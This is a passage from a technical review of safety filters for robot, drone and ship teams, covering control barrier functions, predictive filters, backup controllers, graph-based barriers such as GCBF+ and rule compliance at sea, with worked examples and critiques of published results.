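These boats won't collide, but they will get stuck nose to nose. Each policy keeps commanding full speed ahead, and the filter keeps replacing that command with the nearest safe one, which is to go straight ahead slowly. As a result, the filter never steers the boats around each other.

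### Why the barrier has to include braking

The example assumes that a boat changes speed the moment it receives a command, which is a reasonable approximation for a 60-gram robot but a poor one for a boat. Suppose each boat is already moving at 2 metres per second and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. Each needs four seconds and 4 metres to stop, so together they need 8 metres, but they can travel only 5 metres between them before they break the limit. The filter can command 0.94 metres per second, but even with full braking the boats can't slow down in time, and they stop 2 metres apart.

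A filter that started running when the boats were further apart would do better. With a gain of 0.5, it starts slowing them at 17.4 metres, where it requires each to brake at 0.54 metres per second squared, slightly more than the boats can manage. With a gain of 0.4, it starts at 21 metres and never requires more than 0.42. At this speed, then, a lower gain can compensate for weak brakes. It won't help if the boats go faster, or if a pier keeps them from detecting each other until they are 10 metres apart.

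A better solution is to include speed in the barrier. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, call two robots safe if they could still stop outside the required distance by braking as hard as possible from now on. This gives

closing speed ≤ √(2 × (a₁ + a₂) × (distance − required distance))

where a₁ and a₂ are the two braking limits. At 10 metres, our boats could close at √(2 × 1 × 5), or 3.16 metres per second. To close at 4, they must be at least 13 metres apart. Under this definition, boats that are 10 metres apart and closing at 4 metres per second are already outside the safe set, and the filter's task is to make sure that they never get there.

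Drones and boats often take commands for force or acceleration. Acceleration doesn't change a distance immediately, so if h depends only on distance, the command doesn't appear in dh/dt and the filter can't change dh/dt by adjusting the command. Ames and colleagues solve this with a condition that also includes the second derivative of h, where the acceleration does appear. The designer still has to check that the vehicle can produce the acceleration the condition requires.

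With two vehicles, the filter also needs a rule for dividing the correction between them. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt divide it according to braking ability. If one boat can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared and a heavier one at 0.1, the lighter boat takes five sixths of the correction. Each robot can then run its own filter, and the safety proof still holds as long as all of them follow the rule. The proof doesn't cover encounters with swimmers or other people's motorboats, because they won't follow the rule.

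Wind and current cause further trouble. According to *Adaptive Robust Quadratic Programs using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2020), the exact condition depends on the true disturbance, which a real controller has no access to. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbed system may leave the original safe set but stays within a larger version of it. If gusts push the two boats together at 0.2 metres per second and the filter's model leaves this out, they can end up 4.6 metres apart with the original barrier and a gain of 0.5. Setting the filter to 5.4 metres allows for this, but only if no disturbance is stronger than the expected gusts. The filter in the river trials left current out of its model, which may help explain the boats' near misses.

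### Planning an escape at every step

A barrier filter uses only the current state and how it is changing. A predictive safety filter plans a sequence of commands at every step and carries out only the first, as in model predictive control. The first command is as close as possible to the policy's command, and the planned path must avoid all obstacles and end in a state from which a known controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. For a boat, this could mean moving slowly enough to stop within the open water around it.

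The filter computes the rest of the plan to check that the vehicle can still stay safe after the first command. At the next step, the filter can reuse what remains of the old plan and extend it with the known controller. So if the filter starts with a safe plan, it always has at least one, as long as the model is accurate and the obstacles behave as predicted.

In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023) tested such a filter on a simulated 24-kilogram model of a supply ship. An RL policy steered the ship, and the filter planned 25 seconds ahead in half-second steps. Each plan took less than 10 milliseconds on average. The filter treats a change of heading as a smaller correction than a change of thrust, so the ship tends to steer round obstacles instead of stopping in front of them.

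On three kinds of randomly generated course, the unfiltered ship completed 98, 96 and 95 out of 100 runs without a collision. With the filter, it had no collisions in 300 runs. Vaaler and colleagues then tested the ship on maps of the Trondheim fjord in Norway with recorded ship traffic. On a route across the fjord, the filter reduced the collision rate from 17 per cent to zero. But the filtered ship had one collision in 100 runs at the fjord's narrow entrance and two in 100 among small islands.

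The collision at the entrance came from a wrong prediction. The filter assumes that every other ship will keep its course and speed for the next 25 seconds, but one ship turned towards the simulated vessel when they were already close. Real crews would probably have tried to avoid the collision, but the recorded ships couldn't react. Among the islands, the filter also left the simulated vessel stuck in some runs, because the gaps between islets were too narrow for it to keep the required distance.

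The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because it received the position, shape and velocity of every nearby ship, while the policy had only a simulated laser scanner and no obstacle velocities. When the filter also had to rely on the scanner, it did not prevent every collision with moving ships during training.

Vaaler and colleagues also gave up part of the theoretical guarantee. In difficult situations, there may be no plan that meets every limit, and a filter that returns no command is useless. They therefore made the distance limits soft, so the solver can break them but incurs a penalty. This is a sensible engineering choice, but the filter can then return an unsafe plan.

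When one vehicle in a team moves to avoid danger, it may enter another's path. *MROPE* (Rosetti, Pichierri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem without having the drones exchange plans. Each drone receives its neighbours' current positions, draws a line halfway between itself and each neighbour, and plans to stay on its own side. Every plan must end with the drone at a standstill. In a simulation with eight drones, each drone's filter needed less than 40 milliseconds per decision. A central filter for the whole team needed nearly 400 milliseconds, but only 142 were available.

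The drones' task was to follow a moving target among obstacles. A team of five succeeded in nearly all runs when the target moved at up to 0.21 metres per second, well below walking pace, but less often at higher speeds. Rosetti and colleagues attribute the drop to each drone not knowing where its neighbours will go next. Four real drones completed an indoor test without colliding, with a workstation doing the calculations. Some limits are soft here too, and the researchers have not proved that a drone with a safe plan will always find another safe plan.

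### Switching to a backup controller

Run-time assurance handles an unsafe command by taking control away from the policy. A monitor passes on the policy's commands unchanged while the vehicle has a sufficient safety margin, and switches to a trusted backup controller when it doesn't. The classic version is the Simplex design, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller can be an opaque neural network because safety depends on the monitor and the backup.

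The monitor must determine whether the backup could still avoid danger if the policy kept control until the next check and took the worst possible action. Suppose the backup for our two boats is full braking and each has a top speed of 2 metres per second. They need 13 metres to stop in time. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the boats can close another 0.4 metres between checks, so it has to switch to the backup at 13.4 metres. If it checks once a second, it has to switch at 17 metres.

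A system that overrides the policy also needs a rule for giving control back. If it gives control back as soon as the boats have slowed down, the policy may speed them up again, and control could switch back and forth indefinitely. A simple remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

Finding a good backup can be the hard part. A quadrotor can hover, but a fixed-wing drone needs clear air to circle in. If several drones are carrying one load, they have to switch to the backup at the same time, which requires a fast radio link.

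The same backup manoeuvre can also define a barrier function. Ames and colleagues set h equal to the smallest safety margin that would occur if the vehicle began the manoeuvre immediately. For two boats 10 metres apart, each moving at 2 metres per second, the margin is −3 metres because they would stop 2 metres apart and the required separation is 5. If they start 14 metres apart, the margin is +1 metre. With this barrier function, the filter can correct commands gradually instead of switching controllers. But it has to simulate the manoeuvre and calculate how the result changes with every part of the state, which gets harder as the number of vehicles grows.

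### How often the filters intervene

The two boats allow a rough comparison of the three designs. A barrier filter with a gain of 0.4 starts to slow them at 21 metres and makes small corrections from then on. A monitor that checks ten times a second does not intervene until 13.4 metres, then brakes at full power. A predictive filter may wait even longer, because it can use any escape manoeuvre it finds, including a turn. Vaaler and colleagues observed that their filter often did not intervene until the last moment when the ship could still avoid a collision, so the ship came very close to obstacles.

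| Design | Effect on the policy's command | What the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Small, early corrections, depending on the gain | A model of the vehicle, a valid barrier function, and the current positions and speeds of nearby vehicles |
| Predictive filter | Late corrections, sometimes large | A model of the vehicle, a forecast of how obstacles will move, a safe final state and enough computing power |
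| Run-time assurance | None, then full replacement | A trusted backup and a reliable test of whether it still works |

Fewer interventions are better for the mission, but they leave less room for error. A filter that waits until the last safe moment relies on its model to predict braking distances, current and other vehicles accurately. For small boats in a current, it seems wiser to accept earlier corrections.

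### Training with the filter on or off

A designer can train the policy without a filter and add one afterwards, or keep the filter on throughout. Keeping it on prevents most crashes during training. In an early phase of Vaaler and colleagues' training, the unfiltered ship crashed in about 40 per cent of runs, while the filtered ship never crashed on the same course with fixed obstacles. The filtered ship's runs also lasted longer, so it met a larger number of dangerous situations in each run and seemed to need fewer runs to learn.

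The policy may never learn to avoid unsafe commands, because the filter always corrects them. Vaaler and colleagues tested this by training four policies with the filter on and then switching it off for 100 runs among fixed obstacles. The policies differed in what their reward penalised: being close to obstacles and heading towards them, having a command corrected by the filter, both, or neither.

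| Penalty during training | Runs without a collision, filter off (%) |
|---|---:|
| Closeness and corrections | 99 |
| Closeness only | 99 |
| Corrections only | 94 |
| Neither | 23 |

Without either penalty, the policy relied on the filter almost completely. Tests with the filter on would not have revealed this, so anyone who trains this way should also test in simulation with the filter off.

Filtering can also cause training to credit a reward to the wrong command. If the policy proposes 2 metres per second and the filter reduces it to 0.94, the reward results from going at 0.94. Crediting it to the proposal would give a false estimate of the value of going at 2 metres per second. *Collision-Free Path Planning for Multiple Drones Based on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by putting the corrected command into the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the critic learns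 the value of the corrected command. The quadratic program is differentiable, which means the training software can calculate how a small change in the proposal would alter the corrected command, and use this to adjust the policy according to what the drone actually did.

In a flat simulation with three drones and two obstacles, this method caused about one eight-hundredth as many collisions during training as the same kind of algorithm without a filter. Its success rate in 100 test rounds was 43 per cent higher than the unfiltered version's. These large improvements come from the filter and the modified loss together. The experiment didn't include a version with a filter and an ordinary loss, so it doesn't show how much the modified loss contributes.

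The method may also do little to make the policy less dependent on the filter. If one boat's filter turns proposals of both 2 and 1.5 metres per second into 0.94, the outcome is the same, so training does not favour the slower proposal. A penalty on corrections, like the one Vaaler and colleagues used, would favour it.

Adding the filter after training is simpler and lets engineers protect a policy they already have. But the filter can put the vehicle in situations that never came up in training, such as sitting motionless in front of another boat. Researchers have measured how much this can reduce performance for ships (see "Making vessels obey the rules for preventing collisions at sea"). For a new policy, training with the filter on and penalising both closeness and corrections seems better, based on the evidence from Vaaler and colleagues.

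### AttentionSwarm's claim of a guarantee

A barrier function supports a guarantee only if the designer can specify h and show that the vehicle always has a command that satisfies the condition. The filter must also enforce the condition at every step, and disturbances must stay within the limits the proof assumes. The multi-drone method does not meet these requirements because it lets the filter relax the condition when no command satisfies it.

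In *AttentionSwarm*, Tadevosyan, Serpiva and colleagues (2025) trained two palm-sized drones to race and land near moving obstacles. Their method departs further from the standard, but they make a stronger claim, stating in the abstract that CBFs "formally guarantee safety". The method is a variant of MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable penalty. A neural network replaces the multiplier that sets the size of the penalty, and gives more weight to the obstacles that matter most at the moment.

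Tadevosyan and colleagues describe the result as a soft constraint. In their published algorithm, the drones carry out the policy's commands directly, with no quadratic program or other check in between. The paper also doesn't define a safe set or prove that the drones stay in one. The network may well make a useful penalty, but the paper calls it a control barrier function without showing that it has the properties of one.

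The results don't support a guarantee either. For racing, the paper reports that in simulation, all flights avoided collisions when there was one obstacle and 95 per cent did when there were three, which would mean one crash in every 20 flights. It mentions 15 racing runs, but 14 successes out of 15 would be 93 per cent, so the 95 per cent figure must come from a larger set of runs that doesn't appear in the paper. In the landing task, the learned policy succeeded 87 per cent of the time, a modest improvement on the 80 per cent achieved by an earlier method.

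## Avoiding collisions in large teams

The barrier filters described so far keep one pair of vehicles apart. A team of n vehicles has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so eight drones form 28 pairs and 1,024 drones form 523,776. At any moment, most pairs are too far apart to risk a collision. The main difficulty is that a drone with several close neighbours has to satisfy several constraints with a single command, and sometimes no command satisfies them all.

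### Three boats in a narrow channel

Suppose three boats are in line in a channel too narrow for passing. They must stay at least 5 metres apart, and each can speed up or brake at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. The middle boat is stationary. The outer boats are each 8 metres from it and heading towards it at 2 metres per second.

If the left boat brakes while the middle boat accelerates away from it, the gap between them stops shrinking after two seconds, at 6 metres. A barrier that includes braking therefore classifies this pair as safe, and the middle and right boats too, for the same reason. But the middle boat can't move away from both neighbours at once. Even if the outer boats brake as hard as they can, they stop 8 metres apart, and three boats need 10 metres, so at least one pair will end up too close whatever the middle boat does.

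The pairwise rule lets the outer boats keep their speed until they are 7 metres from the middle boat, but they really need to start braking at 9. In between, every pair looks safe and the team isn't. Sooner or later one constraint requires the middle boat to go right while another requires it to go left, and the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. (Ships can get into a similar bind when the right-of-way rules give them conflicting duties; see "Making vessels obey the rules for preventing collisions at sea".)

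Engineers call such a region a leaky corner. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) demonstrate one with three simulated air taxis that start roughly a kilometre apart. Although each pair is inside its own safe set and all three aircraft try to avoid a collision, they still come closer together than permitted.

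In principle, the designer could compute the safe set for all three aircraft together. For a pair, the computation has five variables: two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for the speeds. It took less than an hour on one graphics processor. A third aircraft adds four variables. On a grid with 50 points per variable, that multiplies the work by 50⁴, or 6.25 million, so a one-hour computation would take about 700 years. Neural networks can approximate such sets, but certifying the result is still an open problem.

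### When everyone stops

In the method of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, a robot brakes as hard as it can when its filter finds no solution. Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on simulated agents in their GCBF+ paper. Nearly all the agents stayed safe, but many never reached their goals because of deadlock, where vehicles block one another and none can make progress without breaking a constraint.

Tuning the filter doesn't solve the problem either. With a gain of 0.1, hand-made pairwise barriers were about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer agents reached their goals, and that share fell as the space became more crowded. With a gain of 1.0, safety fell because agents approached one another faster and then needed more acceleration than they could produce to avoid collisions. A central filter that computed all the agents' actions together was too slow to test with more than 32 agents.

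### One barrier for a whole neighbourhood

GCBF+ replaces the separate pairwise barriers with a single function h for each drone that accounts for all its neighbours at once. It represents the situation as a graph whose nodes are the drones and the points where their laser scanners detect obstacles. Edges link each drone to every node within its sensing radius and carry information such as relative position and velocity. They appear and disappear as the drones move.

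An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so it can't easily handle a drone that has two neighbours now and twelve a minute later. A graph neural network can, because it processes each neighbour with the same small network and adds up the weighted results, however many there are. Another small network then turns the sum into h.

The weights reflect how much each neighbour matters. In the trained networks, they fell to almost zero as a neighbour approached the edge of the sensing range, so h didn't jump when a drone came into range. Such a jump would break the barrier condition.

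The policy is a second graph network. A quadratic program could find safe commands instead, but a drone's h also changes when its neighbours move, so the program would have to find commands for the whole team at once. Zhang and colleagues solve it only during training, and teach the policy to imitate the solutions. In operation, a drone doesn't need to know its neighbours' commands.

Training uses eight agents and eight obstacles. In each round, the program

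1. runs the current policy and labels the situations that occur. A collision is unsafe. For most of the vehicle models, a situation counts as safe only if the agent also avoids collisions for the next 32 steps, or about one second. The rest get no label, because an agent heading for a wall too fast to stop hasn't crashed yet but isn't safe either;
2. adjusts h to be positive in the safe situations and negative in the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition;
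3. adjusts the policy towards the solution of the quadratic program, which is the nearest safe command to that of a simple goal-seeking controller.

What the controller imitates in the third step makes a big difference. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, in which the learned controller was trained to stay close to the goal-seeking controller. That controller could fly straight through an obstacle, so the two parts of the training objective conflicted. Imitating the program's solutions removes the conflict because they already satisfy the current barrier. More agents also crashed when Zhang and colleagues labelled the data by looking ahead only four steps instead of 32.

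### A theorem for any team size

The theorem behind GCBF+ applies to teams of any size and makes two assumptions. The first is that h is a valid graph barrier function, meaning that in every possible state the agents have commands that satisfy the barrier condition for all of them. The second is that no collision is possible while every agent's h is zero or positive. Under these assumptions, a team never has a collision if it starts with every agent's h zero or positive and always uses commands that satisfy the condition. The 2023 version proved this only for a fixed number of agents.

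One function, h, is enough for a team of any size because h depends only on an agent's neighbourhood, and only a limited number of agents can fit within sensing range without colliding. A larger team has more neighbourhoods, but a valid h must already cover each of them.

The theorem assumes a valid h, but training produces only a candidate, and the program checks the condition only on sampled situations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that proving it for every situation is difficult, if not impossible, for networks like these. The theorem therefore explains why a valid h could work for a thousand drones, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained h is valid.

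Training also gives reason to doubt that h is valid in a crowd. It uses teams of eight, so no agent can have more than seven others in range. The two-dimensional training area is 4 units square and the sensing radius is 0.5, so an agent starts with an average of about 0.3 others in range. The densest two-dimensional tests put 1,024 agents in an area 8 units square, which raises the average to more than 12 and makes most neighbourhoods unlike anything in the training data.

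### What happened with 1,024 agents

GCBF+ kept more than 80 per cent of agents safe in crowded teams of over 1,000, which is impressive for a policy trained with eight. Even so, about 200 agents in such a team could collide. The simulated agents carry on after colliding, so the others do not have to avoid wreckage.

The main measure was the success rate, the share of agents that reached their goal without colliding. GCBF+ beat the best hand-made barriers by up to 20 per cent in teams of up to 256 agents. With 1,024 agents, it beat leading RL methods by up to 40 per cent. In the most complex settings, where the simulated vehicles had nonlinear dynamics, its success rate was only "over 55%", compared with less than 10 per cent for the 2023 version.

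Crowding seems to matter much more than team size. When Zhang and colleagues spread 1,024 agents over a square 32 units on each side, 16 times the area used in the densest tests, more than 98 per cent succeeded, even with 128 obstacles.

Deadlock remains the weak point of GCBF+. As density rose, fewer of its agents reached their goals. Nearly all the agents trained with InforMARL, an RL method that penalises collisions, still reached theirs, but many more of them collided on the way. InforMARL rewarded agents for arriving, so they could learn to take a detour. GCBF+ relies on a simple controller that steers agents straight towards their goals and cannot get them out of a deadlock.

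The researchers also tested palm-sized drones called Crazyflies. Groups of up to eight swapped places across a circle, and groups of six did so in 32 trials without a collision. With large obstacles in the way, six drones succeeded in all eight trials. Four more drones took off from moving ground robots, and each landed on the robot opposite. These are good demonstrations, but 32 trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 9 per cent.

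### Learning to reach the goal as well

DGPPO, a later algorithm than GCBF+, removes the need for a model of how the vehicles move and a goal-seeking controller to start from. It builds a graph barrier into policy optimisation, the kind of RL that most of the learned controllers here use. Its barrier works in discrete time, so the condition requires h to keep at least a set fraction of its value, say 90 per cent, from one step to the next, rather than limiting how fast h falls. The training program can check this on simulated runs without equations of motion.

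DGPPO also changes how the policy learns from its two objectives, the task and safety. At each update, it calculates the change to the network that would most improve each objective, then removes any part of the task change that is parallel to the safety change. For example, if the safety change points north and the task change points south-east, only the eastward part of the task change remains. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* that DGPPO still depends on a hand-set schedule of penalty weights, which can make the agents too cautious in a crowd.

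They also criticise GCBF+ for looking only one step ahead, so that agents get very close to one another before they react. Their own method, HJB-GNN, learns three functions together: a graph barrier, a policy, and a value function that estimates how much it will still cost an agent to reach its goal. The value function takes the place of the ready-made goal-seeking controller. In the theory behind the method, the best command has the form

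command = goal-seeking part + λ × safety part

where λ is a multiplier that the method works out separately for each agent at every moment. If the goal-seeking part satisfies the barrier condition on its own, λ is zero. If it falls short by 0.6, and each unit of the safety part makes up 0.3, then λ is 2. An agent therefore gives up only as much progress as safety requires. This is quite different from the multiplier in Lagrangian training, which sets one price for the whole team. In a simulation with four unmanned vessels in an area of 2 by 1.5 metres, only the vessel that was heading for a collision had a non-zero multiplier.

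Wang and colleagues prove that agents following this formula stay safe and reach their goals, which would rule out deadlock. But the proof assumes that a valid barrier exists, so it has the same gap as GCBF+. It also assumes a value function that depends only on the agent's distance from its goal. In a crowd, the true value also depends on which other agents are in the way, so this assumption seems doubtful where deadlock is likely.

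HJB-GNN was trained with eight agents and reportedly works with hundreds and even thousands, with significantly better safety than GCBF+. Eight real Crazyflie drones also used it to swap places around fixed obstacles and a large obstacle that moved at random.

Ahmad and colleagues' HMARL-CBF method splits the problem into two levels. An upper policy chooses a skill for each agent, and a lower policy carries out the skill under barrier constraints. This hierarchy should help with deadlock because the upper level can learn which agent should go first, which a filter that only corrects the next command cannot do.

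### Layered safety: staying out of conflicts

Choi, Aloor and colleagues propose that if nobody can guarantee safety in a three-way conflict, the policy should learn to avoid getting into one. The idea comes from aviation, where collision-avoidance systems on airliners assume that a conflict involves no more than two aircraft, and earlier planning normally ensures this. In their layered safety approach, a learned policy does the planning and a filter handles the remaining conflicts between pairs of vehicles.

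The filter uses reachability analysis. For every relative position and motion of a pair, a program computes in advance how close the two vehicles will get if both do their best to stay apart. Subtracting the required distance from this closest distance gives a barrier function. Unlike the learned barriers, it comes from an exact formulation of the problem for a known vehicle model, and it accounts for the vehicles' limits on speed, turning and acceleration.

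The program repeats the same analysis, assuming that the neighbouring vehicle does the worst thing it can. This gives the conflict range, the distance beyond which the neighbour can't force a collision. For the drones, the required separation is 0.5 metres and the conflict range is 1 metre. For air taxis that have to stay 2,200 feet (670 metres) apart, it is 4,600 feet (1.4 kilometres).

Choi and colleagues prove that a vehicle can avoid collisions with all its neighbours if each pair is in its safe set and at most one neighbour is within the conflict range. The vehicle can cooperate with that neighbour, and the others are far enough away to keep clear whatever the vehicle does. The proof doesn't cover the middle boat in the channel, because it has two neighbours within its conflict range.

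However, the proof is written from the point of view of a single vehicle, whose neighbours may get in one another's way while avoiding it. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee covers only pairs of vehicles and that they rely on training for the rest.

#### Training for fewer conflicts

During training, the policy loses points only when at least two neighbours are within the conflict range. For each one that is getting closer, the penalty is

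(conflict range − distance) × distance × closing speed

If two neighbours are 0.8 metres away and each is closing at 0.5 metres per second, a drone receives a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 for each, or 0.16 in total. With one such neighbour, it receives no penalty. The policy can therefore learn to rely on the filter when passing close to a single drone, but to avoid crowds, which the filter can't handle.

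The filter is off for the first half of training. It then turns on, and the required distance grows gradually from zero to its full value. A strict filter from the start would stop the agents from trying different actions, and they would learn to hang back.

In operation, each vehicle filters its command against only the neighbour with the lowest barrier value. This avoids contradictory constraints, but the filter ignores all other neighbours. *MAD-PINN* (2025) similarly uses reachability to select the neighbours that matter most for safety.

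#### Drones and air taxis

The researchers trained layered safety, DGPPO and a hand-made barrier filter on four simulated drones, then tested them on eight. The eight drones started in a line and had to reach another line in a different order. With layered safety, every drone arrived and none came too close to another. With DGPPO, every drone also arrived, but drones were too close in 9.1 per cent of the recorded data. With the hand-made barrier filter, drones were too close in 8.8 per cent of the data, and only 93 per cent arrived. DGPPO's task was harder because it had to learn from experience what layered safety gets from a model of the drone.

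Three real drones also flew through two shared waypoints and landed in 12.95 seconds, using a policy trained with the filter. When they used a policy trained without it, the flight took 25.29 seconds. The filter held one drone back in flight, so it missed its first waypoint and had to go round again.

Air taxis are a tougher test because they can't stop. The simulated ones had to fly at 30 metres per second or more, and they turned slowly. In one scenario, eight aircraft merged into a single corridor towards San Francisco, and in the other, 16 flew along two crossing corridors. In the table, "too close" is the percentage of the recorded data, over 25 runs, in which aircraft were within the required separation of 1,500 feet (460 metres).

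| Training | Merging: travel time (s) | Merging: too close (%) | Crossing: travel time (s) | Crossing: too close (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter, no penalty | 675.6 | 0.055 | 987.4 | 0.058 |
| Filter, no penalty | 617.9 | 0.042 | 780.5 | 0.129 |
| Filter and penalty | 450.5 | 0.021 | 660.8 | 0.056 |

The full method's clearest benefit was cutting travel time by a third in both scenarios. Near-collisions fell by more than half in the merging scenario, but at the crossing the full method was hardly better than training with no safety measures. If the data contain one record per aircraft per second, 0.056 per cent is about six aircraft-seconds per run, which is small, but a hard constraint would allow none.

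The penalty doesn't always help the mission either. In the simulated three-drone flight, the policy trained with the filter but no penalty was slightly faster, at 16.1 seconds against 16.9, and reached slightly more waypoints.

### Giving each drone its own space

MROPE, the predictive filter of Rosetti and colleagues, avoids contradictory constraints by keeping each drone on its own side of the line halfway between it and each neighbour. The space within these lines always includes the drone's current position, so a drone that can stop in time has a permitted position it can reach.

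This caution requires extra space. In the channel, an outer boat would have to stop 2.5 metres short of the halfway line, to leave half the required separation. It needs 4 metres to brake from 2 metres per second, so it would have to start braking at least 6.5 metres from the line, or 13 metres from the middle boat. With full knowledge of the other boats' future movements, 9 metres would be enough, because the middle boat isn't using the half of the gap that the strict rule reserves for it. MROPE loosens the rule for the later steps of each plan, which gives the drones more freedom but weakens the safety argument.

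Obstacles could still overload the filter, since each one adds a constraint. Rosetti and colleagues replace them all with a single ellipse of free space around the target the team is following. Increasing the number of obstacles from 4 to 100 hardly changed the computing time. The ellipse becomes long and thin in a narrow gap, so the drones go through in single file without a special rule.

MROPE plans the team's movements with an optimisation method and corrects them with its filter. No part of it is learned, although the same filter could in principle correct the actions of an RL policy. MROPE was both faster and more accurate than a central filter. With four drones, few enough for the central filter to keep up, MROPE's tracking error was about 10 centimetres, compared with about 50 for the central filter.

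### What each method has to communicate

The methods need very different information from the other vehicles while they operate.

| Method | Information about other vehicles |
|---|---|
| GCBF+ | Relative position and, for most vehicles, velocity of neighbours in range |
| HJB-GNN | States of neighbours in range |
| Layered safety | Position, speed and goal of neighbours in range, and the proposed command of the most critical one |
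| MROPE | Positions of neighbours, running estimates of the team's centre and shared costs, and limits set by obstacles that others have detected |

GCBF+ and HJB-GNN can in principle work without any messages, because a vehicle could measure other vehicles' positions and velocities with its own sensors. The standard form of layered safety needs messages because both vehicles in a pair solve the same problem using both proposed commands, and each carries out its own half of the answer. They have to exchange those commands at every decision, ten times a second for the drones and once a second for the air taxis. The slow underwater link described earlier could carry the commands but would deliver them far too late. Another version of layered safety avoids this exchange by assuming the worst about the other vehicle's command, but the vehicles have to keep further apart.

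With MROPE, the drones send several messages per step. They agree on the ellipse by repeatedly swapping the obstacle limits that matter most, which took three rounds in one simulated example with five drones. Rosetti and colleagues used this shared calculation in only one simulation, and a central program computed the ellipse for the repeated trials and the real flight.

None of these methods has had its communications seriously tested. In the real flights of GCBF+, layered safety and MROPE, a computer on the ground calculated every drone's commands, and an external system tracked the drones' positions. Choi and colleagues say they didn't analyse the effect of limited communication range.

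GCBF+ needs no messages about neighbours' commands because it assumes that all neighbours run the same policy. That assumption fails for swimmers and for ships with human crews.

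## Making vessels obey the rules for preventing collisions at sea

A ship with a human crew follows the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGs) rather than the policy that a team of unmanned boats runs. An unmanned boat that also follows the COLREGs is easier for the crew to predict. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* that an international code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous ships to follow them (see "Accidents, certification and law"). The COLREGs are difficult for engineers to work with because they are written in ordinary language and deal with two vessels at a time.

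### Who gives way

The COLREGs recognise three kinds of encounter between vessels on a collision course:

- Head-on: both vessels turn right.
- Crossing: the vessel that has the other on its right gives way. It turns right and passes behind the other.
- Overtaking: the faster vessel, coming from behind, gives way and may pass on either side.

In a crossing or overtaking encounter, the vessel that does not have to give way, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed. If it turned to help, it could move into the path of the vessel avoiding it.

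If the give-way vessel doesn't do enough, the stand-on vessel has to manoeuvre after all. The rules also let any vessel depart from them to avoid immediate danger. A controller therefore needs to work out which duty its vessel has and when that duty ends, but the COLREGs don't give a distance or time at which it ends.

### Turning a rule into a formula

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, write the rules in temporal logic, as Zheng and colleagues did with the safety requirement for their package-pushing robots. They use three operators. G(x) means that x holds at every moment from now on, F(x) means that x holds at some later moment, and x U y means that x holds until y does. The stand-on rule is the shortest:

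G( keep ⇒ ( no_turning U ¬keep ) )

The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". In words, whenever the ship has a duty to keep its course, it doesn't turn until that duty ends.

Each term stands for a numerical test. "Keep" is true if the two ships are on a collision course and the other ship is either overtaking or coming from the left. "No_turning" is true while the ship's heading has changed by less than 10 degrees since the duty began.

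To test for a collision course, the program computes a velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other ship kept its velocity. Krasowski and Althoff look 420 seconds ahead and include near misses, meaning passes within two ship lengths. Suppose two ships are travelling at 6 metres per second on courses at right angles, each 2.5 kilometres from the point where the courses cross. They would collide in 417 seconds, so the crossing rule has just begun to apply.

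The formula for a crossing encounter adds deadlines. If the program predicts that the situation will last for at least 60 seconds, the give-way ship must turn right by at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds and be off the collision course within 200 seconds. In the example, it would then still be about 1.3 kilometres from the crossing point.

These figures are the researchers' interpretation of the law. Another engineer might prefer 30 degrees and could easily find and change the figure in a formula, whereas an interpretation built into a reward is much harder to find. A program can also check recorded voyages against the formula, or search for encounters in which a controller breaks it (see "Verification and testing before deployment").

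### From the formula to a manoeuvre

A statechart, a diagram of modes and the conditions for switching between them, keeps track of which rule applies. It has six modes: one for no conflict, one for standing on, three for the different give-way duties and one for emergencies. The emergency rule takes priority over the give-way rules, which take priority over the stand-on rule.

Krasowski and Althoff prove that two ships can never meet the conditions for more than one type of encounter at once. Much of the proof relies on dividing the view from the ship into sectors that don't overlap. For instance, a head-on ship must be within 5 degrees of straight ahead, while a crossing ship that has right of way must be between 5 and 112.5 degrees to the right. Once a give-way manoeuvre has begun, its rule stays in force until the ships are no longer on a collision course or an emergency begins. Otherwise,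 a ship halfway through its turn might switch to a different rule because its view had changed.

If the ship has to give way, the program searches for a suitable manoeuvre. It starts with turns in the required direction that change the heading by at least 20 degrees in 40 seconds. Two of the available turning rates are fast enough, turning the ship by about 28 and 41 degrees. The program simulates each turn, assuming that the other ship keeps its course and speed and adding a safety margin around it. A manoeuvre passes if the two never touch and are no longer on a collision course at the end.

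If neither turn passes, the program adds another 40 seconds, in which the ship either continues to turn or straightens out at a constant or increasing speed. It repeats this until at least one manoeuvre passes or the total reaches 200 seconds. Once the ship straightens out, its acceleration must stay the same, which keeps the number of combinations small.

In a crossing or overtaking encounter, the program can reasonably assume that the other ship will hold its course, because the rules require it to. In a head-on encounter, the other ship should also turn right, so the same assumption makes the program choose a larger turn than necessary.

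### When the other ship doesn't give way

In an emergency, the program can't rely on the other ship to follow the rules, so it computes the ship's reachable set, meaning every position the ship could occupy during the next three minutes. The calculation assumes a top speed of 10 metres per second and an acceleration of up to 0.045 metres per second squared in any direction. A ship moving at 5 metres per second could be 81 metres to either side of its expected position after one minute, and about 730 metres after three. The program also allows for the size of the hull. If holding course and speed would take its own ship into this region, the emergency controller takes over.

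The controller has three manoeuvres to choose from:

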